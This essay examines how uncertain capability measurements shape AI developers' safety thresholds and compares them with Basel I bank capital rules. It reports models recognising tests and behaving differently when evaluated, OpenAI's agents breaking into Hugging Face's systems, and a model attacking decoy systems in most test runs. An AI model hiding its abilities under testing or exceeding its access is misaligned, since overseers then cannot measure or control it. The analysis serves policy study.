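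A trend can help a developer decide when to have safeguards ready. If the horizon doubles every 131 days, a factor-of-two error in measuring it equals about four months of progress, so the developer could allow for the error by preparing four months early. But a trigger depends on the result for a particular model, and progress comes in jumps. Cotra, who works at METR, notes that Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 with an estimated horizon more than twice as long. In January 2026 she used the trend to forecast a horizon of about 24 hours for the end of the year, and by March she thought this was much too low.

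A trigger could instead be based on the speed of progress, where the trend is more useful. In a November 2026 report on Anthropic, METR estimated that the company's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (quoted in Zvi, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). The 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is strong evidence of acceleration but doesn't settle whether the pace had doubled.

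### The elicitation gap

All these calculations take the model's passes and failures as given, but those results also depend on how well the testers draw out its abilities. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test drew out of a model and what a more capable or determined user could. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation gave two scores for the same model on the same set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI-designed features to manage the information the model keeps available as it works.

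ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the figure for comparing models, because the standard harness is the same for all of them. For a danger trigger, 99.9% is more relevant, since a determined user will pick the best tools available. Although standard procedures are one mark of a mature measurement, the one used here produced a score 37% below what the model could do, a larger bias than the 30% in the earlier buffer example.

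METR's results also depend on the software around the model. In January 2026, METR ran five models on the original tasks with both its old and its new testing software. Two of them, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better with the old software. The horizon for o3 was 94 minutes with the old software and 78 minutes with the new. METR now tries different set-ups on a small group of practice tasks before each main test. This reduces the gap, but testers can never rule out that someone will find a better set-up later.

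Academic papers are an even less reliable guide to what AI can do, because researchers often test weak or outdated models. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) identified 18,574 papers from 2022 to early 2026 that evaluate language models. It compared the models tested with the best one available at the time, using an index from Epoch AI, a research institute. The median paper's models were 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The true gap may be smaller, because most papers give no testing date and Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate it. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model in the index, the median gap was 3.52 points.

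Many papers also leave out how the researchers used the model. Reasoning models can work through a problem before answering, but only 21.2% of the full papers on them reported whether this feature was on. Yet about half of all abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. Gringras and Salahshoor didn't repeat any tests with newer models, so they can't tell which findings would change. Still, a regulator who used this literature to judge whether AI had reached a threshold would probably be too reassured.

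### Errors in the questions and answers

Sometimes the test is faulty. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair problems, was long a main measure of coding ability. In February 2026 OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed. As The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or a sixth of the whole set) had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training.

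Faulty checks lower scores and leaked problems raise them, so a score can look plausible while containing both errors. Epoch AI now rates the benchmark as flawed, and it has also had to repair one of its own tests. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes a revision of Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems that addressed errors in 42% of them.

Such errors matter more as models improve. A few wrong answer keys barely affect the score of a model that fails 95% of the problems, but errors in the test may cause many of the remaining failures of a model that solves most of them. If a test wrongly rejects a sixth of correct solutions, a trigger set at 90% might never fire, even for a model that solved every problem without cheating.

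### Test recognition and the evaluation gap

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and may behave differently when tested. If a model holds back in a test of dangerous abilities, the result understates those abilities. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its test environment. METR found the model's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had detected and reported it. If later models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection.

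Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the wider mismatch between how AI systems perform in tests before release and how they perform in practice. Some of the best evidence comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report on how the company's researchers use AI agents. In October 2026 the agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure was 35%, up from 13%. Even on the lowest of METR's three estimates, GPT-5.6 Sol should succeed at more than half of tasks of either length.

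In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes from data of this kind that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research. The comparison is loose because OpenAI used different tasks and estimated both the human times and the success rates. But METR itself accepts that time horizons vary enormously between kinds of work, and has found them 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. Even within OpenAI, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

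METR's tasks are tidy and automatically scored, so they probably overstate how well a model would do at real research. Weak elicitation understates what a model can do, and a company's own staff may get more out of a model than outside testers can. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at list prices. Nobody has measured either bias well enough to correct for it, and the confidence interval around a time horizon doesn't account for either.

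## What did AI developers do when the evidence was ambiguous?

Anthropic and OpenAI have had to make release decisions with tests like these. From May 2025, they usually added safeguards because they couldn't rule out that a model had crossed the threshold, not because they had concluded that it had. OpenAI has since reported that one model definitely crossed its threshold for hacking. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities, citing the tests' uncertainty as one of three reasons.

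### Biological weapons: precaution without proof

Anthropic faced the first of these decisions with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the threshold as the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

The most direct evidence came from a planning exercise. Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63%. Anthropic calculated the ratio as 2.53. In its threat analysis, it considered a ratio of up to 2.8 an acceptable risk and a ratio of 5 or more a significant additional risk. Opus 4 was below the 2.8 threshold, but Anthropic thought it was too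 close to rule out the danger.

That was a reasonable reading of such a small trial. Each of the two averages had a margin of 13 points, and if the control group had scored 22% instead of 25%, the ratio would have been above 2.8. The trial also couldn't have confirmed the danger, because with the control group at 25%, even perfect plans would have scored only four times as high. The raw gain could have been at most 0.75, which is below Anthropic's alternative threshold of 0.8.

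Other tests gave conflicting results. On two long virology tasks, Anthropic treated a score below 50% as ruling the danger out and a score above 80% as ruling it in. Opus 4 scored 83% on one and 72% on the other. But it beat experts on only 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, short of the threshold of 27. A virology quiz didn't help, because an earlier Claude model had already scored above the expert average.

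Anthropic said at the time that its policy required the stronger ASL-3 safeguards if a model reached the threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it. After its previous release, Anthropic had also decided to apply ASL-3 to its next most advanced model even without finding that the model had reached the threshold, partly to gain practice. It reserved the right to remove the safeguards if later tests showed that Opus 4 did not need them.

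Two months later OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It reported no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this, but applied the "High" safeguards anyway.

The improvement over earlier models was small. On ten hard questions that required searching the scientific literature, ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3, an earlier OpenAI model. On a set of virology troubleshooting questions, it did no better than its predecessors. OpenAI argued that those predecessors were already on the cusp of "High", and that several small gains could together cause a model to reach that level. This is a good argument, because if a developer compares each model only with the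 one before, a long series of small improvements may never set off the trigger.

Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote on X that releasing the model without these safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible", even though nobody could be sure it was dangerous (quoted in Fortune, 2025). The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, praised the decision as good precaution in *Risky Business*. The review *ChatGPT Agent* objected that OpenAI's standard for "High" security was so vague that outsiders couldn't check whether the company had met it.

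OpenAI then justified the same rating for GPT-5 in almost the same words, and it was still treating new models as "High" in biology in February 2026. A precaution for one release had become its normal practice, although no measurement had yet shown a model crossing the threshold.

### Hacking: from warning signs to working attacks

OpenAI's "High" level for hacking covers models that remove existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes three "canary" tests, one for each skill that the company had found in past attacks that caused severe harm. GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model to pass all three. OpenAI considers passing them necessary but not sufficient for a "High" rating, so it concluded only that it could not rule out "High".

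The evidence was again uneven. GPT-5.3-Codex did no better than its predecessor on professional hacking puzzles. On a test of how consistently a model can break into web applications, it scored 90%, up from 87%, a difference of about one challenge out of 34. The big gain was in simulated networks, where it solved 12 of 15 scenarios, up from 8. OpenAI counted a scenario as solved if one of 16 attempts succeeded. Irregular, an outside security laboratory, tried the model on its own set of multi-stage attacks, and the model solved none.

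OpenAI and the Midas Project, a watchdog group, also disagreed about what the rating required. The Midas Project argued that a "High" rating in hacking obliged OpenAI to add safeguards against the model itself deceiving people or sabotaging safety work. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that this was a misreading, but conceded that the wording of its framework was "ambiguous". It argued that those safeguards applied only when the model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Seven months earlier, the review of ChatGPT agent had criticized the same ambiguity and noted that OpenAI didn't seem to measure autonomy. Better hacking tests would not have settled the dispute, because it was about what the rule meant.

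A model reaches OpenAI's next level, "Critical", if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. On 25 July 2026, Fortune reported that safety experts thought the behaviour of OpenAI's rogue models might mean the company had already passed its own red lines. OpenAI continued to rate GPT-5.6 Sol, its strongest released model, as "High". But on 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" for an upcoming model, Astra. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements.

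Twenty-five days later, OpenAI changed "cannot rule out" to a positive finding. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the evidence. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of writing attacks for known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it built an attack that broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the host computer. It also found several flaws in a well-protected operating system and combined them to go from an ordinary user account to full control of the system.

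This is much stronger evidence than any developer has had about biological weapons. A tester can let a model attack real software on an isolated machine and see whether the attack works, so the test closely resembles the real danger. The first definition still left room for judgement, because it requires "many" systems and OpenAI described successful attacks on one browser and one operating system. The remaining doubt was about how widely Astra could carry out such attacks, not whether it could.

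The finding didn't lead to a long delay. OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks, but that was because its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that the company restarted its largest paused training run on 28 August, announced the "Critical" finding on 1 September and released the model two days later. At first, only a small group of testers could use the most advanced hacking features.

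OpenAI justified Astra's release by citing tests of its safeguards. In a set of attempts to get round the models' restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into decoy systems in 56% of runs and Astra never did. These tests are as new as the capability tests, and a model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. Once Astra had clearly crossed the capability threshold, the difficulty was therefore in measuring its safeguards rather than its abilities.

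### "Cannot rule out" as a working standard

Anthropic has also had to decide whether its models can automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. In February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold, but warned that confidently ruling it out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Anthropic still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for every model clearly stronger than Opus 4.5. It would have had to produce a similar document if it had found that the model crossed the threshold.

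| Date | Model | Threshold | Finding | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Weapons help for people with basic training | Not ruled out | ASL-3 safeguards |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | "High", biology | Not ruled out | "High" safeguards |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | "High", hacking | Not ruled out | Monitoring and limits on access |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Automating entry-level AI research | Not crossed, but harder to rule out | Sabotage risk report |
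| 7 August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | "Critical", hacking | Not ruled out | Stricter security, some work paused |
| 1 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | "Critical", hacking | Crossed | Release with restricted hacking features |

In four of these six decisions, the developer acted only because it could not rule out a capability. That standard works as a safety margin, but nobody has stated how large the margin is. Anthropic's first policy did give a number, requiring tests to leave room for a sixfold increase in scale. In October 2024, the company admitted that its methods couldn't make confident predictions of that kind.

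When a rule doesn't set a number for how much doubt is enough, the developer decides. Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic tested alongside Opus 4, scored 55% and 63.5% on the two virology tasks. Both scores were in the middle zone, where Anthropic's rule called for further evaluation. Anthropic decided that Sonnet 4 didn't need ASL-3, mainly because it had helped people much less than Opus 4 in the planning exercise and experts had found it less worrying. That was probably right, but someone who gave more weight to the virology tasks could have decided otherwise.

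Once every new model passes the easier tests, the safeguards become permanent. This is tolerable when safeguards are cheap. Anthropic expected its classifiers to add only moderate computing costs, and later described the cost of ASL-3 as reasonable. A false alarm that stopped a company from training its next model would cost far more.

### Why Anthropic changed its policy

In May 2025 Anthropic still described its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. Karnofsky, who worked on the new version, said its biggest change was the move away from an implied commitment to pause.

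The first of Anthropic's three reasons was what it called a "zone of ambiguity". Some of its models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company couldn't tell whether they had passed it, and it judged the science of evaluation too undeveloped to give decisive answers. Slower, more realistic studies hadn't solved the problem. The laboratory trial with novices, which Anthropic had supported, produced ambiguous results, and stronger models were available by the time it finished.

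Anthropic's second reason was political. It had hoped that a company reaching a threshold could use its test results to persuade other companies and governments to act. But governments had moved slowly, and policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth. In the United States, federal discussion of AI safety had made little progress.

The third reason was that one company might be unable to meet the requirements for more capable models. Anthropic had never fully defined the levels above ASL-3, but expected them to include protection against attacks by governments. It cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, that concluded the highest level of security for model weights was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within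 two years. He saw no plausible way to have the security ready by then without a pause, possibly lasting years, or restrictions with a similar effect.

The measurement problem alone doesn't explain the change. The old policy already had a rule for what Anthropic should do when it was unsure, and Anthropic had followed it with Opus 4. By the company's own account, ambiguity instead weakened its case for action by others. Even a perfect test wouldn't have removed the third reason, because if it had shown that a model was over a higher threshold, Anthropic would have had to pause or break its promise.

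But poor measurement makes burdensome requirements harder to justify. Under the old rule, a model that Anthropic couldn't rule out as dangerous would have needed the same safeguards as one it knew to be dangerous. This was a small burden when the safeguard was a classifier, but when no company could build the required safeguard, the rule could have stopped Anthropic for years over a false alarm.

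### What replaced the pause

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The stricter measures are now mostly recommendations to the industry. Anthropic must also publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it describes as public but nonbinding, and will grade its own progress towards them. Every three to six months, it must publish a Risk Report on what its models can do, how they might cause harm and what safeguards are in place. Outside experts must review these reports in certain circumstances, which didn't yet apply to Anthropic's models in February 2026.

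The thresholds remain, but crossing one no longer commits Anthropic to stop until its safeguards are adequate. For the most dangerous capabilities, the policy is therefore closer to a disclosure rule than to a trigger regime. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified in the policy that it may still pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate. A later revision that month gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's board, the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

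Anthropic has also kept adjusting the thresholds. One refers to AI doubling the rate of progress, which readers pointed out could mean either faster growth in what AI systems can do or more productive researchers. Anthropic specified the first meaning in April. In May it revised its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons to better match the danger it had in mind. Both changes may be improvements, but they show that even the definitions weren't settled.

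### Was measurement an excuse?

Critics of the new policy doubt that the problem was ever mainly technical. Some say Anthropic employees had described the old policy to them as a binding promise, which the company dropped when keeping it was about to hurt the company. Others point to the money Anthropic's leaders stand to make if the company keeps growing. On this view, uncertain tests were a respectable reason for a decision that competition had already forced. Some critics also find the political reason less convincing, because they think a leading developer can influence the political climate by publicly arguing for a pause. One noted that the European Union's code of practice for AI already tells companies to proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable.

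Karnofsky replies that a voluntary pause by one company was never a main goal of such policies. His 2024 paper had suggested an escape clause for a developer whose less careful rivals were catching up. He expects a company that paused alone today would look alarmist and help its competitors. He also argues that the old policy distorted Anthropic's risk assessments, because an unfavourable conclusion would have had drastic consequences. He thinks the company can describe risks more honestly when it hasn't promised to stop if they are high.

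Anthropic did not invent the measurement problem, despite the charge that it did. It had reported the same uncertainty about Opus 4 nine months before it changed the policy, when admitting it meant adding safeguards. OpenAI, which had no part in the change, reported similar doubts about its own models. Anthropic also openly stated its other two reasons for the change, and it rejected the easier option of defining the higher safety levels loosely enough to comply with.

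The critics have a stronger case about the promise itself. When Anthropic described its commitment in May 2025, it made no exception for what competitors did, and an escape clause in Karnofsky's paper doesn't bind or excuse the company. Karnofsky himself regrets that the original policy gave such a strong impression of a unilateral commitment. He also wrote that he wouldn't want Anthropic to be committed to a pause when it first came to believe its systems were dangerous, because it probably couldn't yet convince anyone else. That objection would apply even if Anthropic's tests were perfect.

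## How did the first Basel capital rules fare with crude risk weights?

Anthropic gave immature measurement as one reason for dropping a binding commitment. In July 1988, by contrast, bank supervisors from twelve countries on the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision agreed on a minimum capital standard for international banks, although they knew their measure of risk was rough. The standard, now called Basel I, probably helped in its early years, mainly by pushing weak banks to rebuild their capital. By its tenth year, some of the largest banks had learned to raise their capital ratios without becoming safer.

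### How the ratio worked

A bank's capital is roughly what it can lose before depositors and other lenders are at risk. By the end of 1992, international banks had to meet this standard:

capital ÷ (the sum of each asset × its risk weight) ≥ 8%

At least half of the capital had to be shareholders' equity and published reserves. The rest could include weaker forms, such as some long-term debt and 45% of a bank's unrealised gains on shares. One country objected to counting the weaker forms at all.

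The Basle Committee's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988) lists five risk weights. Countries could use one of them, 10%, only for certain public-sector loans, so most assets received one of the other four.

| Weight | Main examples | Capital needed for $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Cash, loans to governments in the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) | None |
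| 20% | Loans to OECD banks, and to any other bank for up to a year | $1.6 million |
| 50% | Home mortgages | $4 million |
| 100% | Loans to companies, longer loans to banks outside the OECD | $8 million |

The committee acknowledged that these weights involved "broad-brush judgements". It gave mortgages a 50% weight because they had caused few losses in most countries. Its draft had applied this weight only to loans on owner-occupied homes, but the committee added rented housing because relatively few people own their homes in some countries. According to the Basle Committee's *Outcome of the consultative process on proposals for international convergence*, banking associations throughout the G-10, the group of rich economies behind the agreement, asked for a clear line between safer and riskier countries, even an arbitrary one. The committee based the line on OECD membership, partly because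 the European Community wanted to treat all its members' governments and banks alike.

Other weights had little to do with the chance of default. State-owned companies got 100% so that they would have no advantage over private competitors, and short-term loans between banks got 20% in every country to keep that market working smoothly. In December 1991 the US Congress ordered regulators to apply the 50% weight to apartment-building loans that met certain conditions. A fixed-rate loan, for instance, could not exceed 80% of the building's appraised value, and the building's income had to be at least 120% of the loan payments.

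The weights did not distinguish between borrowers in the same category, so a loan to the world's strongest company needed as much capital as a loan to a company close to failure. The committee recognised little collateral other than mortgaged property, cash and certain government-backed securities. The standard also left out interest-rate risk and the risk of lending too much to one borrower or industry. The committee warned that capital ratios on their own could mislead people about which banks were strong, but it did not estimate how large the error might be.

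Sharp lines between categories also gave banks something to aim at. Suppose a bank promises to lend a company up to $100 million on request, and the company hasn't borrowed anything yet. Basel I converted such promises into equivalent loans before applying the weights. For a promise lasting more than a year, the conversion factor was 50%, so the capital needed was:

$100 million × 50% × 100% × 8% = $4 million

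The factor was zero for promises lasting up to a year, so the bank needed no capital against them. The committee used length as a rough proxy for risk and considered the risk of short promises too small to count. But a 13-month credit line is hardly riskier than a 12-month one. A bank could offer a 364-day line and renew it every year, providing much the same service as a longer line without holding any capital against it.

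### How the ratio became a trigger

Basel I supplied an indicator and a threshold, but it left each country to decide what would happen to a bank below 8%. The United States added a set response in 1991, after a decade of bank and savings-institution failures. *Bank and Thrift Regulation* (1996), from Congress's auditor, the GAO, puts the losses to the deposit insurance funds at more than $125 billion. Regulators had often seen trouble coming and done too little. The GAO's *Bank Supervision* concludes that they could and should have acted more strongly in 37 of 72 cases, and recommends a "tripwire system" that would force regulators to act when they found specific unsafe practices.

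Congress's version, called prompt corrective action, relied mainly on capital. The law, now in the U.S. Code's *Banks and Banking*, sorts banks into five categories and requires harsher treatment as their capital falls. Congress left most of the exact thresholds to regulators, who set them in 1992.

| Category | Ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10% or more | No payouts to owners that would leave the bank undercapitalized |
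| Adequately capitalized | 8% or more | The same |
| Undercapitalized | Below 8% | A plan to restore capital, generally within 45 days, and limits on growth and new business |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 6% | At least one further measure, such as a forced share sale, a merger or the dismissal of managers |
| Critically undercapitalized | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less | Normally closure or a government takeover |

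Banks also had to meet a minimum leverage ratio, which compares capital with total assets and ignores the risk weights. A bank that fell short on either measure was classed as undercapitalized. This was a sensible precaution, because a bank that swapped business loans for government bonds could improve its risk-weighted ratio but not its leverage ratio. The law also lets a regulator drop a measure that is no longer appropriate, if the other banking agencies agree. Regulators could therefore replace an outdated measure without a new law from Congress.

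### Did banks become better capitalised?

Ten years after the agreement, and before amending it, the committee wanted to know what the rules had achieved. *Capital Requirements and Bank Behaviour* (Jackson, Furfine and colleagues, 1999) reviewed more than 130 research papers for the committee and compared the capital ratios of major banks across the G-10 countries.

| | 1988 | 1992 | 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|
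| Average ratio | 9.3% | 9.6% | 11.2% |
| Lowest country average | 6.8% | 8.8% | 9.2% |
| Highest country average | 11.9% | 11.5% | 13.8% |

By the 1992 deadline, the overall average capital ratio had barely changed, but the lowest country average had risen by two percentage points. We would expect this from a minimum standard, since it constrains only banks with low ratios. The larger increase came later, when every country's average was already above 8%, so the minimum explains it less well. It could still have contributed, because banks prefer to keep a margin above the minimum, and supervisors in Britain and the United States set higher ratios for individual banks. Investors may also have been demanding more capital for their own reasons.

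Banks usually raised their ratios by adding capital rather than by shrinking. The review counted each country in each year from 1989 to 1996 as one case. Banks added capital in 92% of the 96 cases, and in 73% they increased both their capital and their risk-weighted assets.

Studies of individual banks also found that those with little capital raised their capital ratios faster. In the United States between 1991 and 1993, as prompt corrective action came into force, undercapitalised banks raised their ratios by 2 to 8 percentage points a year more than well-capitalised ones. In Britain, banks close to their minimum raised theirs by an extra 0.44 percentage points a quarter. The effect in Switzerland was statistically significant but very small.

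None of these studies proves that the rules were responsible. Investors might force a bank that is short of capital to rebuild it even if no regulator did, and researchers had no unregulated but otherwise similar banks for comparison. In the United States, the leverage limit may have been a tighter constraint than the risk-weighted ratio at the time, in which case Basel's weights mattered less. Jackson and colleagues nevertheless conclude that formal minimums appear to have led weak banks to hold more capital, at least initially. They suggest that a common standard made it easier for investors to put pressure on weak banks. If so, it was useful for banks everywhere to calculate the ratio in much the same way, even though the ratio measured risk poorly.

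### The credit-crunch dispute

A bank below the minimum capital ratio can raise capital or cut its lending, but new capital is expensive in a recession. US banks added capital and reduced their risk-weighted assets between 1989 and 1991, while economic growth fell sharply. Some economists blamed the new requirements for a credit crunch, a shortage of loans even for borrowers who would normally qualify.

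The timing alone proves little, because companies want fewer loans in a recession and banks grow more cautious. Berger and Udell tested the theory with data on US banks from 1979 to 1992. If capital rules had caused the crunch, lending should have slowed most at banks with little capital, but in commercial property it slowed more at banks with plenty of capital. Only three of the six types of lending they studied fitted the theory, and their models explained 1% to 6% of the variation in loan growth.

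Peek and Rosengren found better evidence for the theory by studying Japanese banks in the United States. Because these banks counted part of the gains on shares they held as capital, the fall in Tokyo share prices after 1990 reduced their capital for reasons unrelated to American borrowers. Their US branches and subsidiaries then cut lending. Those whose parent banks had the most bad loans reduced property lending in California, New York and Illinois, although conditions in the three markets were very different. Weak demand from borrowers can't easily explain this pattern. Construction suffered as well.

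When small US banks lost capital, large banks increased their business lending, but apparently not by enough to replace all the lost loans. The evidence for an effect on the whole economy is weaker. One study of US states in 1990–91 found no significant link between bank lending and employment growth.

Capital requirements probably reduced lending to some borrowers who depended on banks. Some reduction was intended, since the rule exists to limit the risk a bank takes with little capital. But the crude weights made the cuts more harmful than necessary. A bank that had to shrink saved $8 million of required capital for every $100 million of business loans it cut, whether the borrowers were sound or close to bankruptcy.

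### How banks learned to raise the ratio

The same bluntness encouraged regulatory arbitrage, in which a bank restructures its business to improve its capital ratio without reducing its risk to match. Banks generally regard equity as more expensive than debt, so when a rule requires more equity than a loan's risk justifies, it works like a tax. A bank gains by avoiding it if the savings exceed the lawyers' and bankers' fees.

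In cherry-picking, the oldest method, a bank shifts its lending from solid companies to weaker ones that pay higher interest. All the loans have a 100% weight, so the bank's capital ratio stays the same while its risk increases.

Banks could also reduce the capital they had to hold by making shorter loans. A 13-month loan of $100 million to a bank outside the OECD required $8 million of capital, but an 11-month loan required only $1.6 million. When Jackson and colleagues compared countries with equal credit ratings, they found that lending to countries outside the favoured group was more concentrated in short loans. The weights gave banks a reason to lend this way, though they may not have caused the pattern. Short loans aren't clearly safer, since lenders can all refuse to renew them at once.

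The most important method was securitisation. A bank sells loans to a legally separate company, called a special purpose vehicle, which pays for them by selling bonds to investors. The borrowers' repayments are used to pay the investors. If the bank sells the loans outright, it no longer bears the risk and rightly needs less capital. But banks often promised to absorb the first losses so that the bonds would get a high credit rating.

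In an example from the 1999 review, with its figures read as millions of dollars, a bank starts with $200 million of loans, all weighted at 100%. It has $22 million of equity and a $2 million reserve, which equals its expected losses and also counts as capital. Its capital ratio is 24/200, or 12%.

The bank then sells $42 million of the loans to a special purpose vehicle. Investors provide $40 million, and the bank lends the vehicle the other $2 million on the condition that investors are repaid first. Because the bank would bear the first losses, regulators treat its $2 million as though it were already lost and deduct it from capital. The ratio becomes:

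(24 − 2) ÷ (200 − 42) = 13.9%

The capital required for the $42 million of loans falls from $3.36 million to $2 million. Yet if those loans are typical of the bank's portfolio, their expected losses are only 1%, or $0.42 million. Losses would have to be nearly five times as high before investors lost anything, so the bank has kept almost all the significant risk of loss.

In a more advanced version, the vehicle makes the $42 million of loans itself, so the bank never owns them. Regulators then treated the bank's $2 million as an ordinary loan, which needed only $0.16 million of capital.

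| What the bank does | Who bears the first losses | Capital ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps all $200 million of loans | Bank | 12.0% |
| Sells $42 million, with a $2 million loan to the vehicle | Bank | 13.9% |
| Has the vehicle make $42 million of loans, with the same $2 million loan | Bank | 15.0% |
| Sells $40 million outright | Investors | 15.0% |

The last two banks have the same ratio, although one has got rid of the risk and the other has kept most of it. The leverage limit doesn't reflect this difference, because loans the vehicle owns also no longer count in the bank's total assets. In the example with a 13.9% capital ratio, equity rises from 11.1% of total assets to 13.9%.

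Amending the rule could create new gaps. A 1997 amendment added capital requirements for market risk, which the original agreement had partly left out, but it also set lower requirements for some assets that banks held for trading. A three-month loan of $100 million to a top company required $8 million of capital. If the bank instead bought the company's three-month debt securities and put them in its trading account, the capital required for the company's own credit risk could be as low as $0.25 million.

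By March 1998, the ten largest US bank holding companies had more than $200 billion of non-mortgage securitisations outstanding. This was more than 25% of their risk-weighted loans on average, and close to 50% at several of them. Not all of it was arbitrage, but the figure also left out cherry-picking, private deals and arbitrage through credit derivatives (contracts that transfer the risk of default). Jackson and colleagues concluded that for certain banks, arbitrage was starting to undermine "even the meaningfulness of the capital ratios".

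### Was the arbitrage harmful?

Securitisation could also reduce banks' borrowing costs and widen their range of funding sources, and according to the 1999 review, these were the only motives in many cases.

*Credit Card Securitization and Regulatory Arbitrage* (2003) goes further in the banks' defence. It found that credit card securitisations transferred some risk to investors but left some with the bank, because investors expected the bank to support the deals without a formal promise. The deals allowed banks to avoid minimum capital requirements, but banks still set their capital according to how risky the market thought they were, including the loans they had securitised. They did not seem to be trying to get the most out of government protection. On this evidence, regulators' worries about such deals were exaggerated.

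David Jones, a Federal Reserve economist who had taken part in the 1999 review, saw some benefit in arbitrage. In *Emerging Problems with the Basel Capital Accord* (2000), he described it as a safety valve when the 8% requirement was far higher than a loan's risk justified. He thought that while this gap remained, supervisors could do little to stop arbitrage without broadly restricting financial engineering, which he expected to do more harm than good.

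These arguments weaken the claim that arbitrage made banks dangerous. The 1999 review had found no reliable evidence on that question, partly because nobody had good data on how risky the loans within each category were. But the arguments don't make the ratio a better indicator. If investors were judging a bank by all the loans it managed while regulators looked only at those left on its books, the regulators had the worse measure. And even if a bank judged its own capital needs well, a trigger tied to the regulatory ratio would not reflect that judgement.

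The decline took years because arbitrage was expensive at first. In the early 1990s, a bank below 8% often had few cheaper options than raising capital or lending less. By 1998, banks had standard ways to structure these deals, and credit derivatives were reducing the cost further. The largest banks used arbitrage most because they could spread the fixed costs over more loans, so the ratio became least reliable for the banks whose failure would do the most damage.

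Raising the minimum would not have solved this. A buffer of two percentage points would have increased the capital the bank in the example needed for its $42 million of loans from $3.36 million to $4.2 million. The treatment of its $2 million first-loss position would have stayed the same, so the saving from securitisation would have risen from $1.36 million to $2.2 million. Unlike ordinary measurement error, this error could grow when the threshold moved.

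In June 1999 the committee proposed a reform that GlobalCapital's *The Basel Proposals* describes as wholesale. The new rules had finer risk categories and eventually let some banks use their own risk models, which created other problems.

### The American trigger in the financial crisis

Prompt corrective action faced few serious tests in its first 15 years. Bank failures fell from 180 in 1992 to four in 2004, and none occurred between June 2004 and January 2007. A growing economy could have caused much of this improvement whether or not the trigger worked.

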